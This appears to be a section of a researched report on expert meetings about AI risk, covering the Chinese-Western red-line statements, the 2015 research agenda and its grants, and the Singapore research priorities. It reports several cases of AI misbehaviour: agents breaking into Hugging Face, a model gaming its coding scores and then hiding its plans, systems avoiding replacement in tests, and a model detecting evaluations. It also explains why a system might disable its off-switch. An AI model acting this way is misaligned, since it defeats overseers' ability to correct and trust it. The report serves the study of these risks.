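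| UN panel | Argue for softer wording, or rely on the disclaimer | "The risk of losing control grows as AI systems become more autonomous." |
| European Commission's expert group | Threaten to withdraw | A footnote: "Some of us see this as a long-term risk, but many others find it unrealistic." |
| IPCC | Challenge the grading as authors, then the line in the summary as governments | In a chapter: "There is limited evidence and low agreement that people will lose control before 2060." In the summary: possibly nothing |

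Under the 90% rule at Asilomar in 2017, the sentence would have disappeared without a record.

The Safety Report's version is the most informative of the first three because it explains the reasons for the split, although it would read the same if only a tenth of the members believed the claim. The UN version is probably true, and both halves could sign it, but it leaves out the claim they were arguing about, so readers would think the panel agreed. Only the Commission's footnote shows that the members themselves were divided, and its use of "some" and "many" hints at the proportions. But two of the 52 members got the subject moved out of the main text by threatening to leave, a threat that gives any member willing to make it a veto when a group wants every member's name on the cover.

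The climate panel's wording would be the hardest to misread, since "low agreement" has a set place on a scale. Under its guidance, authors should present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and explain carefully why. Extinction would surely qualify, so the scientists could keep the claim in, but they would not attach a likelihood because evidence this thin doesn't support one. As with the Safety Report's prose, a government could learn that the experts were split, but not whether those who believed the claim put the chance at 55% or 95%.

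Governments find it harder to dismiss findings after accepting each sentence in public, which gives line-by-line approval a large advantage over the other procedures. The 29 countries behind the Safety Report, by contrast, have approved none of its text. However, a full round of climate reports takes six or seven years, and an AI panel working at that pace would still be relying on evidence about the chatbots of 2020. Line-by-line approval would also give a potential veto to the governments whose companies build the technology. The United States couldn't prevent the UN panel from writing that AI may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but under the climate panel's rules, its delegates could have spent days trying to remove that sentence from the summary.

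## How have Chinese and Western scientists agreed on limits for AI?

Since October 2023, senior scientists from China and the West have met five times in small groups, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), to write joint statements about extreme risks from AI. They have been more specific than the UN's panel or the participants at Asilomar in 2017, because no government approves the wording and the participants already take the subject seriously. At the second meeting, in Beijing, they listed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross.

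### Who meets, and who pays

The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, also works there. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023. The organisers give 31 October, which is probably the day they published the statement, just before the government summit at Bletchley Park.

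The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, organises the series. It began as a project of FAR.AI, a research organisation whose chief executive, Adam Gleave, signed the first four statements. According to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, but FAR.AI doesn't name the Forum's donors.

| Dialogue | Co-hosts | Main subject of the statement |
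| --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | The four founders as conveners | The need for coordinated action |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans, proof of safety, verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive their developers |
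| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for the Ditchley statement, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai, though FAR.AI's lists differ by a name or two. Only four of the Ditchley signatories worked in China, compared with 13 of the 24 in Beijing. Most signatories are computer scientists, and the rest include specialists in law and governance and a few company leaders. The Forum refuses money from AI labs, but lab staff have signed its statements, including the head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher in Venice and Shanghai.

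### What the signatories wrote about catastrophe

The Ditchley signatories warned only of "unacceptable risks to humanity" from uncontrolled development. In Beijing they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", from misuse as well as loss of control. "Within our lifetimes" is a loose timeframe, but the 2023 extinction statement gave none.

The Venice signatories thought that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". They also wrote that experts agree AI is likely to surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, which overstates the agreement, since well-known researchers such as Rodney Brooks had long denied it. Futurism complained that the signatories were much clearer about remedies than about the risks and how they would come about. This is fair criticism of the opening paragraph, though the signatories did refer readers back to the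 Beijing red lines.

In Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They wanted developers to test systems before release and monitor them afterwards, and they wanted an international body to coordinate standards for red lines that outsiders could verify.

The London text, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, is mostly about how people will misuse AI. The signatories expected that within a year terrorists, criminals and even individuals with few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. They thought some damage was already likely, and that biological misuse would soon follow. The text mentions loss of control once, near the end, among the risks still ahead. None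 of the Beijing, Venice or London texts includes a probability of catastrophe.

### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes each red line in a sentence or two and calls the list non-exhaustive. The signatories wanted developers and regulators to work out tests before any system came close to a line. They did not specify methods, so most of the checks below are ones an inspector could plausibly use.

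1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts, so this is the line that would stop an intelligence explosion. Testers could give a model its own code and weights in a sealed environment, with some spare servers, and see whether it sets up a working copy. Improvement is harder to check, because developers already use models to write much of their code. An auditor would have to search a company's records to find out whether a person had really considered each step or had just clicked "approve".
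2. **Power seeking.** A system must not take actions "to unduly increase its power and influence". Overseers could log the money, accounts, computing power and permissions that an agent acquires, then compare them with what its task requires. But an agent that books travel needs a payment card, and the signatories didn't define "unduly".
3. **Assisting weapon development.** A system must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers can give one group of volunteers an AI system and another group only the internet, and compare how well they do on harmless stand-in tasks. The London signatories cite controlled studies in which AI gave substantial help with virology protocols. Whether that crosses the line depends on what "substantially" means, and on how much of weapon design a protocol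 covers.
4. **Cyberattacks.** A system must not be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Testers can measure its skill on simulated networks but have to guess at the damage. After release, a developer's logs might reveal an attack, unless the attacker is running a downloaded copy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they chose the target themselves, so whether they crossed this line depends on how much harm counts as serious. A criminal who directs every step of an attack with AI's help doesn't cross it at all.
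5. **Deception.** A system must not be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. This is the hardest breach to detect, because a system that can do it may also pass the tests for the rest. Testers could compare how a model behaves when it seems to know they are watching with how it behaves otherwise, or study its internal computations. A model that misleads its testers only now and then would stay within the wording.

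Three of the lines forbid an ability, which testers can look for before release, but the second line forbids conduct, so overseers may not learn of a breach until it happens.

To enforce the lines, the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. The burden would be on developers to show that their systems wouldn't cross a line. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

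Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the Venice signatories' proposal to add early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the design has a low probability of causing harm, and governments could require independent experts to approve the case before further training or release.

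They also considered how one state could check another's claims, and suggested independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Such checks are difficult because a training run inside a data centre looks much like any other heavy computing from outside, whereas foreign seismologists can detect an underground nuclear test.

By 2026 the emphasis had shifted from red lines, which the London signatories didn't mention, to thresholds for cyber capabilities. The signatories wanted governments and developers to set these thresholds in a legal compact, and reaching one would trigger testing and delay release. Models with the most advanced abilities would go first to trusted defenders, so they could repair weaknesses, and then only to users who had proved their identity. This assumes that such models will exist and that people can manage access to them.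 The Beijing red line on cyberattacks was stricter, but it applied only to attacks that a system carries out on its own.

### How the group agrees on a text

In Beijing, the participants discussed technical risks and regulation for a day and finished with the statement. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.ai, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Venice text was based on the first day's sessions, and policymakers joined on the second day. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes participants drafting and signing the London statement over three days.

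Participants agree to a statement by signing it, and not everyone who attends is listed as a signatory. Zhou Bowen, director of one of the laboratories that hosted the Shanghai meeting, was a prominent guest there but isn't on the list, and the organisers don't explain why. They don't mention a vote, a threshold or a chair who makes the final decision, and they haven't published drafts or rejected proposals. Somebody probably prepared material beforehand, since the London text runs to well over 1,000 words on two technical subjects.

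Agreement is easier because many of the same people come back. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all of the first four statements, so they could build on the previous text instead of renegotiating it.

The bigger advantage is that almost none of the participants dispute the premise. Suppose a third of a group thinks an AI system will never copy itself without being told to. They would find a rule against it pointless, and it would fail under Asilomar's 90% threshold. If the organisers invite only the other two-thirds, the rule passes easily on the same evidence, and the participants can discuss whether it should also cover self-improvement.

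The detailed red lines show what worried experts think governments should do, but not how many experts are worried. Even this group used vague words such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" where it would have needed a number.

### Do the participants speak for anyone else?

The main objection to the dialogues is that the participants have no authority to commit anyone. They don't represent their governments, which control the treaties and much of the money, and their fields didn't elect them. Governments also have other priorities. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first in the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN's global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Most other groups ranked safety first.

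Supporters can reply that some participants have close ties to governments. Karine Perset ran the OECD's AI division when she signed at Ditchley Park, and Sana Khareghani had led the British government's AI office. Signatories in Venice and Shanghai included officials from Singapore, the retired Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, and staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Several participants also work on other international texts. For instance, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua are on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which continues the research agenda from the 2025 meeting in Singapore.

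The other reply is that scientists can keep talking when governments won't. Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with about thirty scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He says they influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and others, and they won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also calls the participants "disinterested", which is hard to say of those employed by AI companies. But the comparison is useful because the Pugwash scientists had no mandate either. Their example suggests that such talks can matter years later, even if governments ignore the first few statements.

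### Traces in official policy

The clearest signs of the statements' influence are small. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements in footnotes to its 2025 report. Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in March 2024, according to the organisers, who don't name the officials or say whether they promised anything. IISD reported that Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at the UN dialogue in July 2026. He may not have taken the idea from the Beijing statement, since the European Commission's experts had argued about red lines in 2019.

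The US and Chinese governments have since started their own talks. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to new AI safety talks, which former US officials argued would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

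The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and say both leaders agreed to the term. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses only "AI". The White House document uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" as the name for the emerging technologies under discussion, so the term does not mean AI that far exceeds people.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States in the talks, said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The London signatories had warned about both in April and had singled out the United States and China as responsible for coordination. No public evidence shows that their statement led to the talks, and the July break-in at Hugging Face gave officials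 an obvious reason of their own to worry.

The channel also falls well short of a red line, and the White House hasn't specified which incidents qualify or which agencies will run it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought these limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed.

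In November, Bessent went further and said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That would be a shared prohibition, but the evidence for it is his account in an interview. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general statement from Xi, that AI should always remain under human control. None of the five Beijing lines deals with military decisions.

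Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The two governments still set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

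## What research did these meetings ask for, and was it done?

Most of the groups that discussed AI's long-term future recommended more research, usually in a sentence or two. The meetings in Puerto Rico in 2015 and Singapore in 2025 each led to a full research agenda. Researchers have since worked on most of the problems in the 2015 agenda but have solved few of them. It is hard to tell how much of that work was due to the agenda.

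### The research priorities of 2015

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published alongside its open letter. Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which claims a share of the credit as "technical agenda author". The three thank Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah for major input into the first version, and 18 other named people for comments.

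"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges input from people at the conference but doesn't describe what changed as a result. The commenters it lists include James Manyika and Michael Osborne, who had both spoken in the economics session, and Ryan Calo, a law professor. Its agenda begins with economics and law and ends with superintelligence. These commenters probably influenced that order, which also suited organisers who wanted to avoid sounding alarmist.

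Under economics, the authors ask which jobs machines will take over and in what order, which policies would help people who lose work, and whether income per head would still be a useful measure in a heavily automated economy. Under law and ethics, they cover privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. They write that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, the makers might face 20,000 lawsuits instead of being thanked for the 20,000 lives saved.

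Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divide the longest part, on computer science, into verification, validity, security and control. They discuss each for the AI of the near future and for systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks.

Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Engineers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking its code mathematically against a precise description of what it should do. AI is harder to verify because robots work in surroundings that their designers only partly know, and learning programs keep changing.

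The long-term version concerns programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose program A will replace itself with program B only if it can prove that everything B does will be safe. B acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, so A has to show that B's proofs can be trusted. If B reasons by the same rules as A, A has to show that those rules never contradict themselves, since contradictory rules can "prove" any action safe. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So A can't approve B in this way, even if B is safe. In 2015 the authors didn't know whether researchers could get around the problem.

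Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ", where φ is an assumption about the world and ψ is the requirement. Even if the proof is correct, the system can be harmful if φ is false or ψ is a bad requirement. The paper's example, from Russell's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If there are 100 grams of dirt on the floor, a robot that vacuums it up once scores 100. A robot that dumps the dirt and vacuums it up again ten times scores about 1,000, so the owner should have asked for a clean floor instead.

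The authors recommend research on systems that learn what people value, because nobody can write down everything we would want from a powerful system. In one method, inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what someone wants from what they do.

Security research aims to stop unauthorised people from manipulating a system. The authors mention Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, as the kind of weakness that better engineering could make rarer. In the long term they also worry about attacks by the AI itself, and they want researchers to design "containers" for systems that might misbehave outside them. This topic was speculative in 2015, but the break-in at Hugging Face made it practical.

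Control is for when the other three have failed: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The short-term example is a car that has to hand control back to a person safely. In the long term, a system might resist being switched off. Suppose a system earns 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that its owners will switch it off first, which earns it nothing. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 8 points. If it can disable the switch by giving up 1 point, it is sure of 9, so it will disable the switch even though nobody gave it any desire to survive.

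The owners could try awarding the system 10 points for being switched off as well. It then expects 10 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables the switch, so it has no reason to interfere. But if they award 12, it gains by getting itself switched off. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it doesn't resist this kind of correction, and the authors thought the problem looked tractable.

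To justify the long-term half of the agenda, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argue that few people would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, "given the track record of such predictions". They cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. These examples are selective. AI researchers had also made many predictions of rapid success that failed, which led to the AI winters. Still, experts have often been wrong in both directions, which is enough to support Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's modest claim.

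The paper ends by discussing the intelligence explosion. It acknowledges the 2009 panel's doubts about the idea, which the open letter had left out. It also mentions that people had called its concerns "anti-AI", a description it "vigorously contest[s]".

### Elon Musk's grants

The agenda received funding almost at once. On 15 January 2015, four days after the letter came out, CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that had supported the conference, announced that Musk was giving $10 million for research grants. Most of it was for technical work on AI, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics. Musk said he was donating because leading AI researchers had called AI safety important. The letter probably didn't change his mind, since he was a speaker at the conference and an adviser to CSER, but it gave him a good occasion to donate.

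The Future of Life Institute issued a call for proposals that referred back to the open letter (*Grants RFP Overview*, 2015). Applicants first submitted 300 to 1,000 words by 1 March. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the institute gave priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could work on advanced AI directly or on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be a first step towards that goal.

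On 1 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute announced that 37 of the nearly 300 teams that applied for grants would share about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015). The institute's archive, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists a total of $6.5 million. The $7 million was a planned figure, so some grants may have ended up smaller.

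Musk's share of this round was capped at $6 million. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than the money would cover. Musk's remaining $4 million was for whichever areas later looked most promising.

Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists some of the amounts. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a centre at Oxford and Cambridge to study AI strategy and policy. That was more than a fifth of the total. Four smaller grants paid for workshops and education, which leaves 32 research projects. They included:

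- a project by Thomas Dietterich on "unknown unknowns", meaning situations that the designers never anticipated, in which a system should act cautiously and ask people for help
- one by Manuela Veloso on robots that explain their decisions
- a study by Benja Fallenstein of corrigible systems, using simplified mathematical models
- one by Seth Baum that maps the steps by which people might build superintelligence and estimates how likely each step is
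- work by Peter Asaro on who is liable when an autonomous system breaks the law.

Several winners had helped to shape the agenda. Russell co-wrote it, and Dietterich, Selman, Francesca Rossi and Heather Roff had commented on it. This is not improper in a small field with outside reviewers, but it makes it harder to tell whether the agenda changed what people studied, because these five were interested in the subject before the call went out.

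After the first round, the institute advised finalists that requests for under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought the low budgets may have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, and may partly explain why deep learning, which turned out to be the most important technique, was "somewhat under-represented".

### What the grantees presented in 2017

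Grant winners reported on their work at the workshop that preceded the 2017 Asilomar conference. Conn's programme groups 26 talks by theme:

| Theme of the talks | Number | Closest priority in 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control and handling uncertainty | 7 | Control |
| Verification, safe self-modification and complexity | 6 | Verification |
| Value learning | 5 | Validity |
| Governance and ethics | 5 | Law and ethics |
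| Education | 2 | None |
| Prediction | 1 | Forecasting of an intelligence explosion |

The sessions grouped the grantees loosely. Katja Grace, for example, spoke in the verification session, though her project studies when human-level AI might arrive. Still, the grantees covered three of the four computer-science questions well. No session was about security, and economics, the first heading in the agenda, was almost absent. Moshe Vardi, who had a $69,000 grant for a one-day summit on AI and work, spoke under governance. A topic without a session could still have received some money, since Michael Webb of Stanford had a grant to study the economic effects of AI but isn't among the speakers.

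The gap probably arose partly because economists could get money for research on jobs from other sources and because the call favoured problems that would still matter if AI far surpassed its current abilities. The call's money therefore went mainly to the long-term half of the agenda, or to near-term work that might lead to it.

Owain Evans of Oxford, for example, worked on a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning, in which programs infer what people want from how they act. These programs usually assume that people act sensibly, so if someone keeps putting off a visit to the doctor, one will infer that they don't want to go. Evans and his collaborators developed methods that allow for procrastination and ignorance. The Future of Humanity Institute reports that he presented them at Asilomar, along with a paper accepted by the AAAI conference.

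### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Two of the 2015 authors, Russell and Tegmark, were on the eight-member planning committee with Bengio.

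The committee wrote a consultation draft before the meeting, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on existing lists of priorities, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. All participants received the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments until it contained what they judged to be "points of broad consensus". Song and colleagues mention no vote or threshold, so readers can't tell who decided that a point had enough support, or on what basis.

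The agenda has three parts. Risk assessment covers measuring how dangerous a system is, including testing what it can do, how often it misbehaves and how much it helps a would-be attacker. Development covers methods for building a trustworthy system. Control covers what people do after release, such as monitoring a system and stepping in when it goes wrong.

The participants didn't need to agree about the danger of loss of control to call for research on it. Song and colleagues cite the disagreement among experts described in the Safety Report and conclude that researchers need better ways to assess the likelihood. One suggestion is to estimate how well the methods people hope to rely on would work. For example, a group at MIT has tried to estimate how reliably a weaker AI system could supervise a stronger one, with a still weaker system supervising that one, and so on.

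Another idea is to avoid combining three traits in one system. Song and colleagues argue that the hardest systems to control act on their own, work across many subjects and are highly skilled, so researchers could look for ways to leave out one of these traits. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly skilled but works on one subject and doesn't act on its own. A robotic lawn mower acts on its own but can only mow lawns. Leaving out a trait is a sound engineering idea, but AI companies are trying to build systems with all three.

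Song and colleagues also identify "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing results. Boeing and Airbus share safety information because a crash of either company's plane frightens everyone's passengers. Similarly, a country that discovers that a new AI system could help criminals worldwide has reason to warn its rivals. One of the paper's examples shows the limits of such sharing, since methods for testing whether a model has a dangerous ability are fairly safe to share but methods that draw out more of that ability are not.

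### The 2026 edition

The group met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, none of which appears in the 2025 list. The steering committee grew from eight to 14 members and now includes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

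The main change is a fourth part on societal resilience, meaning how well society can detect, withstand and recover from harm from AI. In 2025 this was a subsection under control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate part because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone is not enough. They estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. Users can remove the safeguards from downloadable models, and nobody can recall these models after release, so Bengio and colleagues want research on defences outside the models, such as faster repair of software flaws and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

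Testing had also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that when the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model so often noticed it was being tested that Apollo couldn't treat the results as reliable evidence of how well its aims matched its developers' wishes. AI companies have also begun to use AI systems to check other AI systems, so people may struggle to understand the checks. One of the new priorities is to measure how far companies have automated their own AI research. The 2009 AAAI panel had asked for a definition of an intelligence explosion, and the 2026 agenda proposes that outsiders monitor something close to one.

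A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents. They include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and interruptibility, which means making sure people can stop it. The principles are guidance for companies that already use agents, whereas in 2015 the equivalent problem was theoretical and concerned hypothetical systems.

### What stayed and what disappeared

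| Topic | Agenda of 2015 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Proofs about software, robots and self-modifying programs | Proofs, stress tests and study of what happens inside a model | Stayed and grew |
| Validity | Requirements with loopholes; learning human values | The same problems, under "specification and validation" | Stayed |
| Security | Hackers; containers for risky systems | Prompts that get past safeguards; retraining of downloadable models | Stayed, with new threats |
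| Control | Handing over the wheel; systems that avoid shutdown | Monitoring, off-switches, AI that supervises AI | Stayed, now a part of its own |
| Theory of reasoning and decisions | Several long-term problems | One item among many | Shrank |
| Economics | The first heading | Measuring effects on work | Mostly disappeared |
| Law and policy | Liability, weapons, privacy | Policy research out of scope | Mostly disappeared |
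| Self-driving cars | A frequent example | Out of scope in 2026, as a narrow system | Disappeared |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | No heading | A large part of risk assessment | New |
| Societal resilience | No heading | A subsection in 2025, a full part in 2026 | New |

Song and colleagues reuse the 2015 questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" word for word, perhaps because Russell and Tegmark worked on both texts. They also repeat a 1994 warning by Dan Weld and Oren Etzioni that society will reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Weld, a computer scientist, signed the Asilomar principle on capability caution in 2017 with misgivings.

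His and Etzioni's prediction has held up only partly. Bengio and colleagues write that doubts about reliability and security are a barrier to adoption. But they report that in early 2026 OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Many people have evidently used agents without waiting for proof that they are safe.

It is understandable that the Singapore list no longer covers law and economics. The organisers wanted a technical agenda that rivals could agree on, and Americans and Chinese can agree about stress tests more easily than about liability law. Song and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. However, the list now omits some questions that governments most need answered, such as who should pay when an AI agent causes damage.

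### Did researchers solve the problems of 2015?

Researchers have made progress on most of the problems these meetings raised but have settled none of them. In 2015 Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that much remained to be done before anyone could be confident that a learning system would meet its design criteria. Ten years later, Song and colleagues write that formal proofs still can't provide strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave.

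The vacuum cleaner's trick has turned up in real systems. Song and colleagues describe a model that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and wrote "let's hack" before exploiting them. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them. Researchers now understand the validity problem much better, partly because they have seen it happen, and they have found that an obvious remedy can make it worse.

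Security also remains an open problem. Attackers still routinely get past the safeguards of modern systems, and a few dozen steps of retraining on harmful material can undo the protections in a downloadable model. On control, Song and colleagues report that some systems have used their limited abilities to avoid being replaced in certain test scenarios.

Research can be useful even if it doesn't solve the problem it addresses. Nobody in 2015 knew that large language models would dominate, and much of the theory, such as the work on self-modifying programs that reason by proof, doesn't apply to them directly. Research on learning what people want has fared better, since developers now routinely train models on human feedback.

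More research can't solve some of the remaining problems if companies ignore the results. Bengio and colleagues write that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods" and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) has the most detailed evidence on whether the 2015 programme changed what researchers did. After a year and a half, the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These numbers show activity. To find out whether the grants caused it, you have to know what the grantees would have done otherwise, and Open Philanthropy's staff made some rough guesses:

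- Four projects seemed especially likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others looked promising and probably would not have happened without the programme.
- At least some of the six projects on policy and strategy would probably have happened anyway.
- Eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who might well have pursued similar projects without the money.
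- Two grants went to an organisation that teaches reasoning skills and to its summer school.

On these guesses, the programme clearly made nine of the 37 projects possible, and perhaps the four strongest as well. The staff said they had low confidence in these judgements because they hadn't studied the projects in depth. They had also become more worried about relabelling, where researchers describe work they were already doing as AI safety to get a grant. A count of papers doesn't separate relabelled work from new work.

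The evaluators weren't neutral either. Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the programme, and the institute's staff reviewed the page before publication. The page relies on the impressions of two people, one of whom, Daniel Dewey, had co-written the research agenda and helped run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. His doubts are more persuasive because he had an incentive to call the programme a success.

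The best evidence for a wider effect concerns the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research. One of its programme directors contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for wording similar to the institute's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also thought the publicity might be related to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific information linking them. If the letter influenced government calls, that could matter more than the grants, because a public agency can keep funding a subject long after a private donor has stopped.

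AI companies might have done the research even without a research agenda, because customers won't pay for systems that don't follow instructions. Commercial interest probably explains much of the work on making chatbots helpful and on stopping outsiders from hijacking agents.

Commercial interest explains other items on the lists less well. A company gains little from giving outside auditors access to its models, letting a foreign government check its claims, or preparing hospitals for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues write that investment in capabilities still outpaces investment in safety, as you would expect if companies mainly fund the safety work that helps to sell their products. Agendas and public money probably matter most for work that no company would pay for.

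Companies and conferences aren't fully separate causes, because the same people moved between them. As an adviser to Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei sat on the panel that chose the 2015 grants. Of the 11 proposals he backed in the first round, ten went forward and four won funding. By January 2017 he was at OpenAI. Paul Christiano had a grant to study systems that do what a human operator would have done, and Conn's programme lists him at OpenAI too. The grants may have drawn such people into the field, or the companies may have hired people who were already committed to it.

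The question is even harder to answer for the Singapore Consensus. The committee compiled its draft partly from the companies' own lists of priorities, so if those companies now work on the listed problems, that doesn't show they are following the agenda. The 2026 participants hope it will inform research funding, but neither edition comes with a fund like Musk's.

The 2015 programme could still support a better test. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added its money. Researchers could compare the later work of those teams with that of applicants who narrowly missed out. The two groups were probably similar in 2015, so a large difference later would suggest that the grants mattered. Outsiders can't make this comparison, because Open Philanthropy isn't able to share the rejected proposals.

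## Did the choice of participants decide the verdict?

The choice of participants explains some of these verdicts better than others. It explains much of the alarm in the joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists, because almost everyone who signed them already took the danger seriously. It can't explain why Bart Selman co-chaired the reassuring AAAI panel of 2009 and then helped to organise the 2017 conference that adopted a principle on "catastrophic or existential risks".

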